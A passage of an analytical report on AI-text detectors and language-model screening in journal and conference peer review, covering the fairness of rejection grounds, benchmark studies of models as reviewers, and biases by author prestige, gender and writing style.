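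It's also odd to withhold the appeal from the authors with the highest scores. A higher score makes an error less likely, but it doesn't help an author who has been wrongly accused. There was a practical reason, since hearing everybody would have meant reading up to 301 files instead of 123. A shorter appeal for the other 178, such as a look at whatever drafts they had, would have taken extra time, but it would have given a wrongly accused author some way to be heard.

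ICML set a higher standard of proof when it rejected papers over reviewers' use of AI. Its organisers checked every case by hand and, as Agarwal and colleagues report, did not use general AI-text detectors. The NeurIPS organisers tested their detector and looked at authors' records and declarations, but they don't describe anyone reading each flagged paper before rejecting it. Such a reading may not have added much, though, because a reader can see that a paper is poor or sounds like ChatGPT, but not whether its author wrote a first draft by hand.

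### Breaking a rule, hiding it, or doing weak work

Editors sometimes run together three complaints about an AI-written paper that call for different evidence.

Even an excellent paper can deserve rejection if its author broke a rule. Fairness depends on whether the author could have known and understood that rule. The NeurIPS authors knew theirs, although the organisers concede that its terms are "inherently ambiguous". A journal with no such rule cannot fairly reject a paper on this ground, however high the detector score.

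If a manuscript is rejected because the author concealed the use of AI, the offence is making a false statement. An author who declares the use honestly hasn't committed it, even if AI wrote the whole paper. A detector can suggest that a declaration of no AI use is false, and NeurIPS accepted a lower detector score, 50%, when the authors had declared no AI use or made no declaration. But authors may misunderstand what they're declaring. Someone who runs a spelling and grammar checker on every document may not think of it as AI.

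Unenforced disclosure rules can be unfair to honest authors. Some editors who declined to act on Munger's complaints about disclosure told him that their publisher had forbidden formal enforcement. Authors who admit to using AI then invite suspicion that they could have avoided by staying silent, without risking a formal penalty.

If the complaint is that the work is weak, the detector's score is irrelevant. At *Organization Science*, only 15 of the 473 papers whose abstracts scored above 70% earned an invitation to revise. A journal that rejected all 473 on the score would have saved its editors a lot of reading but lost at least those 15. It is arguable whether the journal would be better off, but rejection would clearly be unfair to the people who wrote those 15 papers if no rule forbade what they did, because the journal would be rejecting their work for faults in other people's papers.

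Munger mainly recommends this third ground, that editors should reject bad AI-written papers for being bad. Editors already have full discretion to do so and need not mention AI, and he guesses that getting a paper through a first round of review takes 20 times as long as desk-rejecting it. He applies the same principle to a journal special issue he is helping to run, which assumes that authors use AI at every stage but insists that the results be good.

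The proposal avoids accusing anyone and would work whatever model an author used. But the faults Munger has in mind include prose "not up to the standards of academic research", and he says he can simply tell when a model wrote something. An editor who rejects papers for sounding like Claude acts as an AI-text detector whose false positive rate nobody has measured. Such rejections would also bring back the old penalty for poor English, since second-language authors are the most likely to miss a model's odd phrasing. The advice is fairer if "bad" refers to the argument and the evidence.

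In the same post, Munger says it is plausible that journals should run all articles through Pangram and decide for themselves what score to accept. His colleague Drew Dimmery worries that once journals have built a detector into their systems, it will stay there while its usefulness declines. The collapses that Nakajima and Mizuno found suggest that he's right to worry.

An editor can also look for evidence that the authors don't understand their own paper. In August 2026 Nihar Shah, an editor-in-chief of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, picked ten submissions that were due for desk rejection and invited their authors to talk instead. According to 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026) ("AI-ghostwritten papers exposed?"), one author withdrew the paper, one was too busy and one missed the appointment. Shah held the other seven conversations. In three of them, the authors couldn't answer basic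 questions, such as what a symbol meant or which part of the paper supported a claim in the abstract. He rejected all ten submissions.

These papers were already headed for rejection, so we can't tell from them how common the problem is. But an author's inability to explain a central claim is a more serious reason for rejection than a high AI score, and it would count just as much if a student or paid ghostwriter had written the paper. Conversations are also biased, because an author who understands a proof may struggle to explain it aloud in English to an editor.

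### Is AI authorship a reason in itself?

Some people would reject a good paper because a model wrote it, even if the author broke no rule and disclosed everything. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues, in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), that expert authorship is in itself "evidence that the view is worth thinking about". Readers can't examine every argument from scratch, and an expert's willingness to spend weeks on one gives them a reason to consider it that a model's output doesn't.

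This is the signalling argument again, applied to effort instead of polish. It has some force where a paper is hard to check, as in philosophy, and the NeurIPS organisers say something similar about position papers. But it means judging the author instead of the text. If expert authorship is evidence, so is an expert's fame, and journals that hide authors' names from reviewers choose to do without that evidence. The signalling argument also doesn't apply to an expert who worked out the paper's argument and had a model write it up.

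Peter Singer, who co-edits the *Journal of Controversial Ideas*, takes the opposite view. In *why reject the best?* (2026), he asks what a journal would lose by publishing an AI-written article that meets rigorous standards and discloses its origin. One referee in Daily Nous' *If You Think You’re Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026) is also uncomfortable about rejecting a worthwhile paper because of AI authorship, but has not yet had to decide. The submissions that looked AI-written to this referee could all be rejected for other reasons, such as going on for pages without saying much.

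AI now contributes to major results in mathematics, so AI authorship does not imply weak research. The same Daily Nous referee argues that the proof of a significant result is valuable for the understanding it gives readers, whether a person or an AI mainly wrote it. Readers can check such a proof, so they lose little by not knowing how long a person worked on it. A journal that treated AI authorship as a sign of poor work would still have to reject the proof.

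Many AI-written papers will be neither brilliant nor bad. *The Age of Academic Slop is Upon Us* predicts that competent political scientists will use AI to produce hundreds of papers a year that are sound, narrowly useful and mostly dull. An editor can fairly reject a paper for being dull. A detector's score adds nothing to that judgment, and an editor who relied on it would let equally dull human papers through.

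Reviewers have more freedom than journals here because they are volunteers. Those who sign the *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability* decline to review papers whose prose seems predominantly AI-generated, because they can't assume the authors stand behind every claim. The pledge expressly doesn't endorse accepting or rejecting papers on evidence of AI text alone. The distinction between declining to review a paper and rejecting it is reasonable for one reviewer, but it could disappear if many sign. Some journals already reject papers because they can't find reviewers, and an author whose paper failed for that reason would never learn that the reviewers had suspected AI or have a chance to respond.

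## How well do language models judge manuscripts at triage?

An AI-text detector does not assess the quality of the research, so the editor still has to. Other programs look for copied paragraphs or choose a suitable editor, and a few now recommend rejection. Babker (2026), in *AI-assisted peer review*, argues against combining results on such different tasks into a single accuracy figure. The tasks also differ in the consequences of a mistake and in who bears them.

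### Copied text and misnumbered tables

*AI in scientific writing and publishing* names iThenticate and Proofig among the earliest and most widely adopted screening tools. iThenticate compares manuscripts with published text, and Proofig looks for manipulated images. An editor can rule out a false alarm in a few minutes by comparing the two passages or images side by side, but if the tools miss a problem, plagiarised or fabricated work can be published.

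Other programs check whether a manuscript follows rules. Several journals run statcheck, which recalculates p-values from the other reported statistics. Some submission systems check whether authors have reported details such as randomisation and blinding. When such a program is wrong, authors may be asked to explain or add something already in the manuscript. Babker expects these requests to be hardest on authors with little institutional support.

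Language models can also check whether a manuscript follows a journal's rules, but a simple script can do much of this work. *Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work* (Ozaki, 2026) tested 20 models in August 2026. All of them run on a single desktop computer, so a journal can use them without sending confidential manuscripts to an AI company. One test used an invented manuscript with 40 breaches of a biophysics journal's instructions to authors. The best model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, found 36 of them in 12 minutes. A 220-line script without a language model found 31 in under a tenth of a second, including all four that the best model missed. For example, the script detected that the manuscript cited Table 2 but never Table 1, which the models missed in all 62 runs.

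The comparison probably makes the script look better than it is, because Anthropic's Claude Code wrote both the script and the flawed manuscript, under Ozaki's direction. Still, a journal that tested only the language model would have credited it with 36 catches, although it added nine to what a simple program could catch.

The models had more trouble with the science. Another invented manuscript claimed that a 200-nanosecond simulation showed the saturation of a process with a period of 2.5 milliseconds, which is 12,500 times as long. One of 17 models flagged the mismatch. When Ozaki had the models review a real preprint, the best one raised 6 of the 12 points from three human reviews. Ozaki did not score its other points, so their quality is unknown.

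### Scope and the choice of editor

Elsevier's submission systems extract terms from each manuscript to route it to an editorial team, and IEEE's system uses keywords and other data for the same purpose, according to *AI4Research* (2025). An editor who receives an unsuitable paper can usually pass it to a colleague, so a routing mistake delays the paper by a few days and perhaps leads to less expert reviewers.

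In *Artificial intelligence-aided assignment of journal submissions to associate editors*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to automate the choice of associate editor at *IEEE Transactions on Medical Imaging*. They collected 1,703 papers that 129 associate editors had handled between 2019 and 2024, built a profile of each editor from 80% of the papers, and tested the system on the other 341. The system compared each paper's keywords with the editors' profiles, and compared the text using ModernBERT, a small language model from December 2024.

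The system's first five suggestions included the editor who had handled the paper for 36% of papers, and its first ten did for 54%. Random suggestions would have included that editor for 4% and 8%. Almost all of the success came from the keywords, which alone put the right editor in the first five for 37% of papers, compared with about 10% for ModernBERT's text comparison alone.

A suggestion that differs from the past assignment may be just as good, since several of the 129 editors might suit a paper and the journal may have chosen whoever had time. So Xu and colleagues also tested the system on 991 papers that the editors had written themselves, reasonably assuming that authors know their own papers best. The system ranked the author among its first five suggestions for only 26% of these papers. A managing editor could use such a list as a reminder of who is available, but shouldn't let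 the system assign papers by itself.

Mistakes about scope harm authors more, because a paper that a tool wrongly marks as out of scope may be desk-rejected. The evidence comes mostly from systematic reviews, in which researchers sort thousands of abstracts by written criteria. *The role of large language models in the peer-review process* cites a study in which models found 82% to 98% of the relevant abstracts. At the lower figure, a journal would turn away almost one in five suitable papers. Journals also seldom define their scope as precisely as systematic reviews define their criteria. The three editors of the *International Journal of Public Health* disagreed about relevance, among other points.

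### Three hundred eye papers

Judging merit is the most disputed use. In *Responsible use of large language models*, editors-in-chief of anaesthesia and pain journals agreed to prohibit reliance on models for core editorial decisions, but reached a weaker consensus on letting models help with triage. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* reports that the economics journal *Econometrica* uses an AI tool to find technical errors and unclear passages, but only after conditionally accepting a paper. The author can check a false alarm at that stage, but one at triage could get the paper rejected, and the journal would probably never learn of the mistake.

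In *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers*, Moshirfar, Han and colleagues (2026) had two chatbots from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5, review 300 manuscripts that three eye journals had received in 2023 and 2024. The manuscripts had already been reviewed by 324 ophthalmologists. Two of the researchers graded the tone of all the comments from −2 (very negative) to +2 (very positive) without knowing who or what had written them.

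| | Human reviewers | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended rejection | 73% | 2% | 2% |
| Recommended major revision | 23% | 68% | 31% |
| Recommended minor revision | 3% | 30% | 66% |
| Tone on papers the editor accepted | 0.24 | −0.06 | 0.33 |
| Tone on papers the editor rejected | −1.05 | −0.02 | 0.24 |

If leniency were the only problem, an editor could correct for it, for example by treating "major revision" as a rejection. A worse problem is that GPT-4o's comments were about as negative on the papers that the editor went on to reject as on the others, while the human reviewers were much more negative about the rejected papers.

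The chatbots also made mistakes that a triage editor should avoid. They recommended accepting a laboratory study that belonged in a different journal, and a paper on a surgical technique that cost more than the usual one and had no clear advantages. They praised the format of a case report that several reviewers had criticised for ignoring the usual format.

The comparison is biased towards the human reviewers, because the editor had their reviews when making each decision and did not have the chatbots'. The study also left out papers desk-rejected at triage, so it provides little evidence of how the chatbots would have handled them. Shen et al. (2026) conclude that current open-source models make the wrong decision too often to work without human supervision.

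### Forty heart papers

Newer tools with different instructions have done better. In *AI as a peer reviewer*, Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026) took 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal, which had accepted 20 and rejected 20. They asked Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini (versions not given) to review them to the standard of a high-impact cardiology journal, using "deep research" mode, a slower setting that searches the web. This time 41% of the AI reviews recommended rejection, compared with 36% of the human ones.

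The AI recommendation matched the journal's decision for 27 of the 40 papers (67.5%). The majority of human reviewers matched it for 23 of the 32 papers on which they were not evenly split (72%). The sample is too small to tell whether the two are equally good or one is clearly better. All 40 papers have since been published, so a model searching the web may have come across some of them.

Two editors scored the reviews for qualities such as focus, balance and precision, without knowing which ones AI had written. Other researchers had already rewritten every review in the same format to hide the usual signs of AI. The AI reviews averaged 13.2 points out of 14 and the human reviews 11.4. But the higher-scoring reviews did not predict the journal's decisions any better, so an editor can't judge a manuscript or a review's verdict by how well the text reads.

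### Why overall accuracy misleads

Half of the papers in the cardiology study had been accepted, so a coin toss would be expected to score 50%. In journal triage, where most papers are weak, a tool can score far higher without being useful. The table shows four hypothetical tools sorting 100 manuscripts, of which 70 deserve rejection and 30 deserve review.

| Invented tool | Weak papers it rejects (of 70) | Strong papers it sends to review (of 30) | Overall accuracy |
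|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 70 | 0 | 70% |
| Sends everything to review | 0 | 30 | 30% |
| Strict | 66 | 10 | 76% |
| Lenient | 42 | 27 | 69% |

The strict tool is the most accurate, but it rejects 20 of the 30 strong papers. The lenient tool is slightly less accurate than a tool that rejects everything, but most editors would prefer it because it spares reviewers 42 weak papers and rejects only three strong ones. A journal therefore needs to know both the share of strong papers a tool rejects and the share of weak papers it lets through. A vendor that quotes only an accuracy of 76% leaves out the first, which matters most to authors.

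The AI reviews of cardiology manuscripts favoured publication for 75% of the accepted papers and 40% of the rejected ones. If 20 of 100 submissions to a selective journal deserved publication, reviews with those rates would recommend 15 of those 20 and 32 of the other 80. Their accuracy would be 63%, whereas a journal that rejected everything would achieve 80%.

Time saved can also be a misleading measure. Bichler and Gopal show that stricter triage can shorten the queue for review and still make a journal's published papers less reliable. For example, reviewers might accept 20 good papers and 5 with errors they missed, and reject every unimportant one. If a tool first screens out the unimportant papers, and 5 of the good ones by mistake, reviewers have much less to read, but flawed papers go from 5 of 25 acceptances to 5 of 20. Bichler and Gopal suggest that journals set a minimum for how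 much good work triage must keep, and audit both kinds of error.

### Tests closer to the desk

In *Are AI Tools Tougher Reviewers Than Toxicologists?*, Domingo (2026) asked three AI tools (DeepSeek, Mistral's Le Chat and Kimi K2.6) to act as editors and decide whether to send each of eight toxicology papers to review or desk-reject it. They sent all eight to review, as the journals had. But Domingo had chosen papers that journals had already published, so a tool that sent every paper to review would have got the same result. Domingo acknowledges that the test can't show whether the tools would recognise an unsuitable manuscript.

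*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* reports a larger test that includes rejected papers. Costa Georgantas, who works on a reviewing tool called AIPR, used it to score 300 submissions to ICLR 2026, half of which the conference had rejected. AIPR uses an OpenAI model to rate novelty, rigour, applicability, clarity and citations, and combines the ratings into a score out of 100.

GPT-5.4-mini scores a randomly chosen accepted paper higher than a randomly chosen rejected one 82% of the time. The larger GPT-5.4, which scored 100 of the papers, does so 87% of the time. The sample makes the task somewhat easier than usual, because a third of its accepted papers came from the conference's top tier.

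The lowest scores were the most informative. The conference had rejected 90% of the papers in roughly the bottom fifth. ICLR accepts about 27% of the papers it reviews. At that rate, AIPR would flag about 270 of every 1,000 papers, including 11 or 12 that the conference would have accepted. An editor could manage a second look at the flagged papers, but would lose those 11 or 12 if flagged papers were rejected automatically.

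Georgantas also gave GPT-5.4 a one-paragraph prompt asking how good each paper was. The accepted paper then scored higher 80% of the time, and the gap between this and AIPR's 87% could be due to chance. But AIPR's scores for the same paper typically varied by only 0.7 points between runs, compared with 2.8 for the short prompt. A three-point difference could change the decision on a paper near a cut-off.

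Georgantas fixed the hypotheses before comparing any scores with outcomes, which makes it harder to tune the result, but Georgantas also made the tool, so an independent test would be more convincing. The study excluded desk-rejected papers. To measure how well a model performs at triage, a journal would have to give it every manuscript received over several months, including those the editors desk-rejected, and none of these studies did that.

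### 22,977 reviews in a day

The largest trial so far took place at AAAI-26, an AI conference that reviewed its papers in the autumn of 2025. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI system reviewed all 22,977 papers that entered full review. Reviewing them all took less than 24 hours and cost under a dollar per paper. The system examined each paper in stages, could run code and search the web, and criticised its own draft before finishing. It gave no score or recommendation and replaced no human reviewer.

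AAAI-26 reviewed papers in two phases, and only those that passed the first received further reviews. Senior committee members could read the AI review when making the first-phase decisions, which resemble triage. Biswas and colleagues don't report whether the AI review improved those decisions. Only 14% of the committee members who answered a survey said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

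The survey drew 5,834 responses from authors and committee members, who rated AI and human reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. The AI reviews scored higher on six of nine criteria, with the largest gap, 0.67 points, in identifying technical errors. They scored lower on avoiding errors of their own and on leaving minor issues alone. Of the committee members, 47% thought the AI review found something a human would have had trouble catching, and 49% thought it missed something a human would have caught. Responding was voluntary, so enthusiasts and critics may both be overrepresented.

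The researchers also planted 783 flaws in papers from the previous year's conference and counted how many the system found. They compared the system with the same kind of model working from a single prompt.

| Kind of flaw | Found with one prompt | Found by the AAAI-26 system |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Evaluation of results | 52% | 75% |
| Story (how the paper frames its problem) | 35% | 67% |
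| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |

Even the full system missed about a quarter of the correctness errors, so a paper with a clean report could still have been unsound. Flaws in significance were the hardest to find. The stage that looked for them caught 53%, but the system left some of those out of its final review. In the survey, the most common complaint about the AI reviews was poor judgment of novelty, significance and impact. The table counts the flaws found but not false alarms, and a model both planted the flaws and decided whether the reviews had caught them.

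### Agreeing with editors and being right

Most of these studies treat the journal's past decision as the correct answer, which is convenient but gives a model credit for repeating editors' mistakes. At *Global Health Action*, editors desk-rejected a caesarean study that most of a panel of academics would have sent to review, and a model that agreed perfectly with those editors would reject it too. In the cardiology study, the AI reviews counted as correct when they recommended rejection for 12 of 20 papers, all of which have since been published.

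Editors also disagree with one another. Künzli and colleagues report enough detail about their three editors to calculate how accurate a model would be if it copied the strictest one exactly. It would be 100% accurate when judged against that editor, but would match the other two on 16 and 18 of the 30 manuscripts, or 53% and 60%. A reported accuracy of 60% could therefore come from a poor tool or from a faithful copy of an experienced editor. Desk rejections usually come without reasons, as Nikolić points out, so when two judgments of a paper differ, nobody can look up which was right.

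The same problem affects comparisons of comments. Babker describes a study of 720 comments by human reviewers on 20 medical articles. GPT-4, a model from 2023, fully agreed with only 7% of the comments and didn't agree at all with 79%. GPT-4 may have missed a great deal, or the reviewers may have raised matters of taste. To find out, someone would have to check the comments against the articles.

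Tests with planted errors avoid this difficulty because the researchers know the right answer in advance, but they cover only the errors that someone thought to plant. Researchers can also test models on calculations with a definite answer. In October 2026, Chandra and colleagues reported in *TheoPhysEval* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had correctly solved 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, at an average cost of under $3 each. The researchers had at first marked several of its answers wrong, then found that the errors were in the human solutions. If they had measured only agreement with those solutions, they would have counted these correct answers as mistakes.

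A recent model's objection to a calculation therefore deserves a check, even when the authors and two reviewers saw nothing wrong. GPT-4o's poor results on the eye papers are a weak guide to what recent models can do. But the physics problems were well defined, whereas a model screening a manuscript has to find the doubtful steps itself. It also has to notice when an author has answered the wrong question, which is a different task from solving a problem correctly.

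### Can a model tell what matters?

*How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* tries to separate the two kinds of judgment. Its researchers had a November 2024 version of GPT-4o score 276 papers from finance conferences held in 2024, then checked which ones a top-three finance journal had published within two years. Those journals had published 18 of them, or 6.5%. After accounting for the authors' standing, a paper with an overall score one standard deviation higher was 2.9 percentage points more likely to have been published in one of those journals.

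GPT-4o had also given separate scores for correctness and clarity, which predicted publication, and for originality and significance, which did not. The researchers then gave the model a well-known guide for referees that stresses importance. With the guide, only the correctness score predicted publication. The clarity and overall scores no longer did, and the originality and significance scores still did not. GPT-5, released in August 2025 and tested without the guide, showed much the same split between correctness and importance. The researchers conclude that models can check whether research is right but not whether it matters.

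That claim is too strong, particularly for GPT-5. With only 18 published papers, the estimates are rough, and the plausible range for GPT-5's significance score includes an effect as large as the one for correctness. The conference organisers had also already chosen these papers, no doubt partly for their importance, so there was much less difference in importance for a model to detect than there would be among a journal's submissions. AIPR bases 70% of its score on novelty and applicability and still separates accepted from rejected papers fairly well, although its ratings may partly reflect a general impression of quality.

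The study also measures importance by what editors published. If GPT-4o rated a paper highly and the top journals declined it, either the model or the journals may have misjudged it. In Siler's study of medical journals, editors had rejected the 14 papers that later drew the most citations. A fairer test would compare, after several years, how well the model's scores and the editors' decisions predicted which papers other researchers used.

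Without the guide, GPT-4o's clarity score predicted publication about as well as its correctness score did. This may mean that polish was still a useful signal in these papers, but it could also mean that editors favour clear papers whatever their content. The clarity score also covers how well a paper explains itself, so it doesn't measure polish alone. The papers date from 2024, and the result may not hold for newer ones.

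At journals where most submissions are technically sound, models' weakness at judging importance matters more for triage than their strength at checking correctness. According to the same guide for referees, most finance submissions are technically sound, and decisions often depend on how much a paper adds. GPT-6 Astra might confirm every derivation in a finance manuscript in minutes, but no study here tests whether it could also recognize that three earlier papers had made the same point, or that few readers would care about the answer.

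## Does AI screening favour some authors or styles over others?

A screening model can make few mistakes overall and still make most of them on papers by the same kinds of authors. This could happen in three ways. A model trained on a journal's past decisions can reproduce its editors' prejudices. A model given the title page can score a paper higher because of its authors' names or university. And a model given only the text can score one writing style higher than another, even when the research is the same.

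### Learning from old decisions

In *AI-assisted peer review* (2021), published before ChatGPT, Checco, Bracciale and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the review outcomes of about 3,300 papers from three computing conferences. The network used only word frequencies, readability scores, and features such as page count, file size and the ratio of text to images, so it could not assess a paper's argument.

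At a wireless communications conference that had accepted about half of the papers, the network predicted 74% of decisions correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing. For two years of ICLR, it predicted the average review score out of 10 with an average error of 0.79 points. Guessing the median score every time would have given an average error of 0.96, so the network did only a little better.

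Word frequencies also reveal a paper's topic, so some of this success may have come from learning which topics reviewers liked. Checco and colleagues offer two other explanations, that badly presented papers may usually contain weaker research or that reviewers may turn against them on first impression. The network would make the same predictions in either case. If the reviewers were prejudiced, a journal that used the network for triage would apply their prejudice to every new submission.

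Checco and colleagues warn that a model trained on past data could also mark down papers with features typical of countries that used to publish little, even after research there had improved. An early version of their own network rated papers higher for certain first names, which they attributed to poor settings.

The training text of general language models includes a great deal about who succeeds in science, even though the models haven't learned from one journal's decisions. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano write 8,000 CVs for invented academics, giving it only a name, a field and a US university for each. In these CVs, 54.6% of the men and 31.1% of the women had tenure, a permanent post. The real US figures are 53.7% and 40.8%, so the gap in the CVs was nearly double the real one. Tenure was also far more common in the CVs of academics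 at Harvard and Stanford than in those of academics at two little-known universities, although in reality it is more common at institutions that do less research.

### The same paper with a different title page

Researchers can test whether such associations affect judgments of papers by changing only the name or university on a paper. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, did this with 330 published economics papers. Four models each rated 27 versions of every paper on a scale from 1 (definite reject) to 6 (accept as is). The table shows how much selected names and universities changed the rating, compared with an anonymous version of the same paper.

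| Shown on the paper | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemma 3 | LLaMA 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading male economist | +0.39 | +0.03 | +0.40 | +0.23 |
| Leading female economist | +0.29 | −0.04 | +0.35 | +0.18 |
| Random male name | +0.09 | −0.05 | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| Random female name | +0.10 | −0.08 | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| MIT | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.12 | +0.11 |
| University of Cape Town | +0.05 | −0.06 | −0.05 | +0.03 |
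| Chulalongkorn University, Thailand | +0.03 | −0.15 | −0.08 | −0.02 |

Many of the differences below 0.1 could be chance, but the larger ones are big enough to matter. GPT-4o mini added 0.39 points for a leading male economist, while it rated papers from the top 25 journals only 0.30 points above papers from journals ranked 51st to 75th.

Claude had the widest gap between MIT and Chulalongkorn, at 0.26 points. But it gave famous economists no bonus, so a journal that tested it only with famous names would have thought it was fair.

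Three of the models rated leading women below leading men, but the men may have been more famous. With random names, where fame isn't a factor, the models did not consistently rate women lower. The models seldom scored a paper low enough to reject it, so the experiment can't show how many desk rejections these biases would cause.

Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, ran a similar test on 252 submissions to ICLR 2025 with nine models, most of them small. They attributed each paper to authors at eight highly ranked and eight low-ranked universities and compared the ratings in pairs. Most pairs tied. When they didn't, all nine models favoured the highly ranked universities:

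- Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite had the largest gap. On papers the conference had rejected, the highly ranked university won 27% of comparisons and the low-ranked one 8%.
- GPT-4o mini favoured the highly ranked university by 16% to 7% on the same papers.
- Llama 3.1 70B was close to neutral. On accepted papers, 97% of comparisons tied and the rest split 1.7% to 1.1%.

A model can slightly favour one university even when it gives papers from two universities the same rating. Suppose it gives a paper from one university a 60% chance of a 6 and a 40% chance of a 5, and the same paper from another university a 55% chance of a 6 and a 45% chance of a 5. It reports a 6 both times, but the averages are 5.60 and 5.55. When the researchers compared such averages for Ministral 8B on accepted papers, the highly ranked university had the higher average in 69% of comparisons and the low-ranked one in 27%, although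 94% of the reported ratings had tied. These percentages count differences as small as a hundredth of a point, so they show a consistent preference but not necessarily a large one. Even a small preference could decide the outcome for a paper on the border between two ratings.

Other signs of status also affected ratings. The models often rated a paper higher, and seldom lower, if its author had 100 publications in leading venues instead of none. One review by Gemini included the minor concern that the University of Lagos "raises a flag for potential resource constraints". Some models favoured male authors and others favoured female authors.

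### Prestige or country?

The low-ranked universities in *Justice in Judgment* included Lagos in Nigeria and Gondar in Ethiopia, so any lower scores for that group may reflect rank, country or both. Howell and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing Harvard and Stanford each with a little-known public university in the same state. They had GPT-4o mini judge ten papers from the journal *PNAS* under 40 invented names, repeating each combination 50 times for each of five questions.

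Affiliation with one of the less prestigious universities lowered the quality score that the model gave as an editor by 1.0% and raised its rate of recommending rejection as a reviewer from 6.7% to 7.2%. Differences by gender and race averaged 0.3% or less, though the model treated women more harshly relative to men at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford.

Prestige had no detectable effect on desk rejection, but the choice of papers may explain this. The model desk-rejected almost exactly 10% of the time, and there were ten papers, so it may have rejected one paper nearly every time and passed the other nine. If so, a name had almost no chance to change the outcome. All ten had also been published in a leading journal, so few were likely to be borderline. With so many repetitions, the study measures the model's bias on these ten papers very precisely, but it is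 much weaker evidence about other papers.

None of these experiments changed only the authors' country, and the nearest evidence comes from a different task. *Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026) asked five models to play a professor who can share an article, a dataset or a CV with only one of two people. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured people from the Global South, mostly those from poorer countries, while two small models favoured the Global North. These preferences may not carry over to triage, because poverty is a good reason to send someone an article they can't afford but not to rate their paper more highly. They do suggest that a country bias could favour either region, depending on the model.

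Removing the title page doesn't always hide the author. GPT-4o mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten *PNAS* papers, until Howell and colleagues altered the titles and abstracts. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) found that models could often narrow down the likely author from a title and abstract when given five experts to choose from. A model screening manuscripts wouldn't have such a shortlist, but it might recognise a well-known researcher's topic.

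Score differences between groups of authors can also remain when the model isn't given author details. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Does ChatGPT score research quality differently by gender?*, withheld these details from ChatGPT for 89,744 UK articles. It still scored papers with a male first author slightly higher in most fields. This isn't necessarily bias against women, since men and women may choose different topics and methods, but a journal that hid authors' names could still find such a gap.

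### Confident papers and papers about failure

Style is harder to test than names, because rewriting a paper can change what it claims. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (*Style over Substance?*, 2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 submissions to ICLR 2026 in four ways, with instructions to preserve the science. One version was confident, along the lines of "this shows that the method works", and another was tentative, along the lines of "this appears to suggest that the method may work". The other two had features that linguists associate with native and non-native writers, respectively. Six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then reviewed the papers.

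The models consistently preferred the confident versions. Native or non-native style had a much smaller effect, which depended on the model. That is fairly good news for second-language authors whose English is plain but correct. The non-native versions had a narrower vocabulary and less varied sentences, but no grammatical mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show how models treat English with errors.

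The result on confidence may reflect a penalty for caution more than a reward for boldness. The original papers had 1.5 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the cautious versions 13.6, so the cautious versions were much further from how these authors normally write. Hedging can also weaken a claim, despite the instructions, and a reviewer might reasonably prefer a paper that claims more. But if the evidence is the same, a model that favours the bolder version gives authors a reason to overstate their results.

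*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found a related bias against papers that mainly expose failures or risks, such as studies of how AI systems discriminate. The study matched these papers with ones that proposed new methods and had received the same scores from human reviewers. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the papers about failures or risks 0.48 points lower out of 10, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored them 0.31 points lower. A journal that screened with these models could turn away some of the research that corrects other research.

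### Do models prefer text written by models?

Li and colleagues also had DeepSeek models write 100 papers on the same topics as 100 human submissions to ICLR. The same three reviewing models gave the AI-written papers higher scores on average, by 0.14 to 0.33 points, and accepted more of them:

| Reviewing model | Human-written papers accepted | AI-written papers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 47% | 56% |
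| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 71% |

Nobody had run the experiments in the AI-written papers. DeepSeek made up the results, although the researchers capped the claimed improvements at those in the matching human papers. A human reviewer might also have missed this, since reviewers normally see only the manuscript. But a triage model that passes most of these papers can't protect a journal from invented findings.

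The papers differed in content, so the scores alone don't prove a preference for AI prose. Li and colleagues asked people with graduate training in computer science to compare the 15 pairs in which the AI-written paper outscored the human one by the most. These readers preferred the human paper in 17 of 30 judgments and the AI paper in 10, and called the other 3 ties. The models were most likely to have overrated the AI paper in these pairs, so the comparison can't show which kind people would prefer on average.

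A better test compares scores for the same paper before and after polishing. When a model rewrote 40% of the text of human-written papers without changing the results, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, just below the acceptance threshold of 6. Some of that increase may be deserved if the polished papers were easier to understand. Sharma and colleagues attributed a similar pattern in real ICLR reviews to leniency toward weak papers, but they compared different papers.

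### Paying for polish again

According to Zheng, human reviewers at ICLR had stopped rewarding long words by 2025, but an AI reviewer still rewarded them. A journal that used such a reviewer for triage would favour long words again, though its own editors may have learned to ignore them.

Suppose two papers each deserve a score of 5.8, and polishing one with AI adds 0.25. With a threshold of 6, the polished paper passes with 6.05 and the other fails. Once most authors polish their papers, more papers pass, and the journal may raise its threshold to 6.25 to limit how many do. As with Spence's useless job requirement, authors who polish then gain nothing, because they still need research worth 6, but an author who writes without AI now needs research worth 6.25.

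If the journal also runs an AI-text detector, polishing a paper with AI improves its score but makes a flag more likely. Authors who write well in English without help can avoid the flag and lose little on the score, while second-language authors have to choose between risking a lower score and risking a flag.

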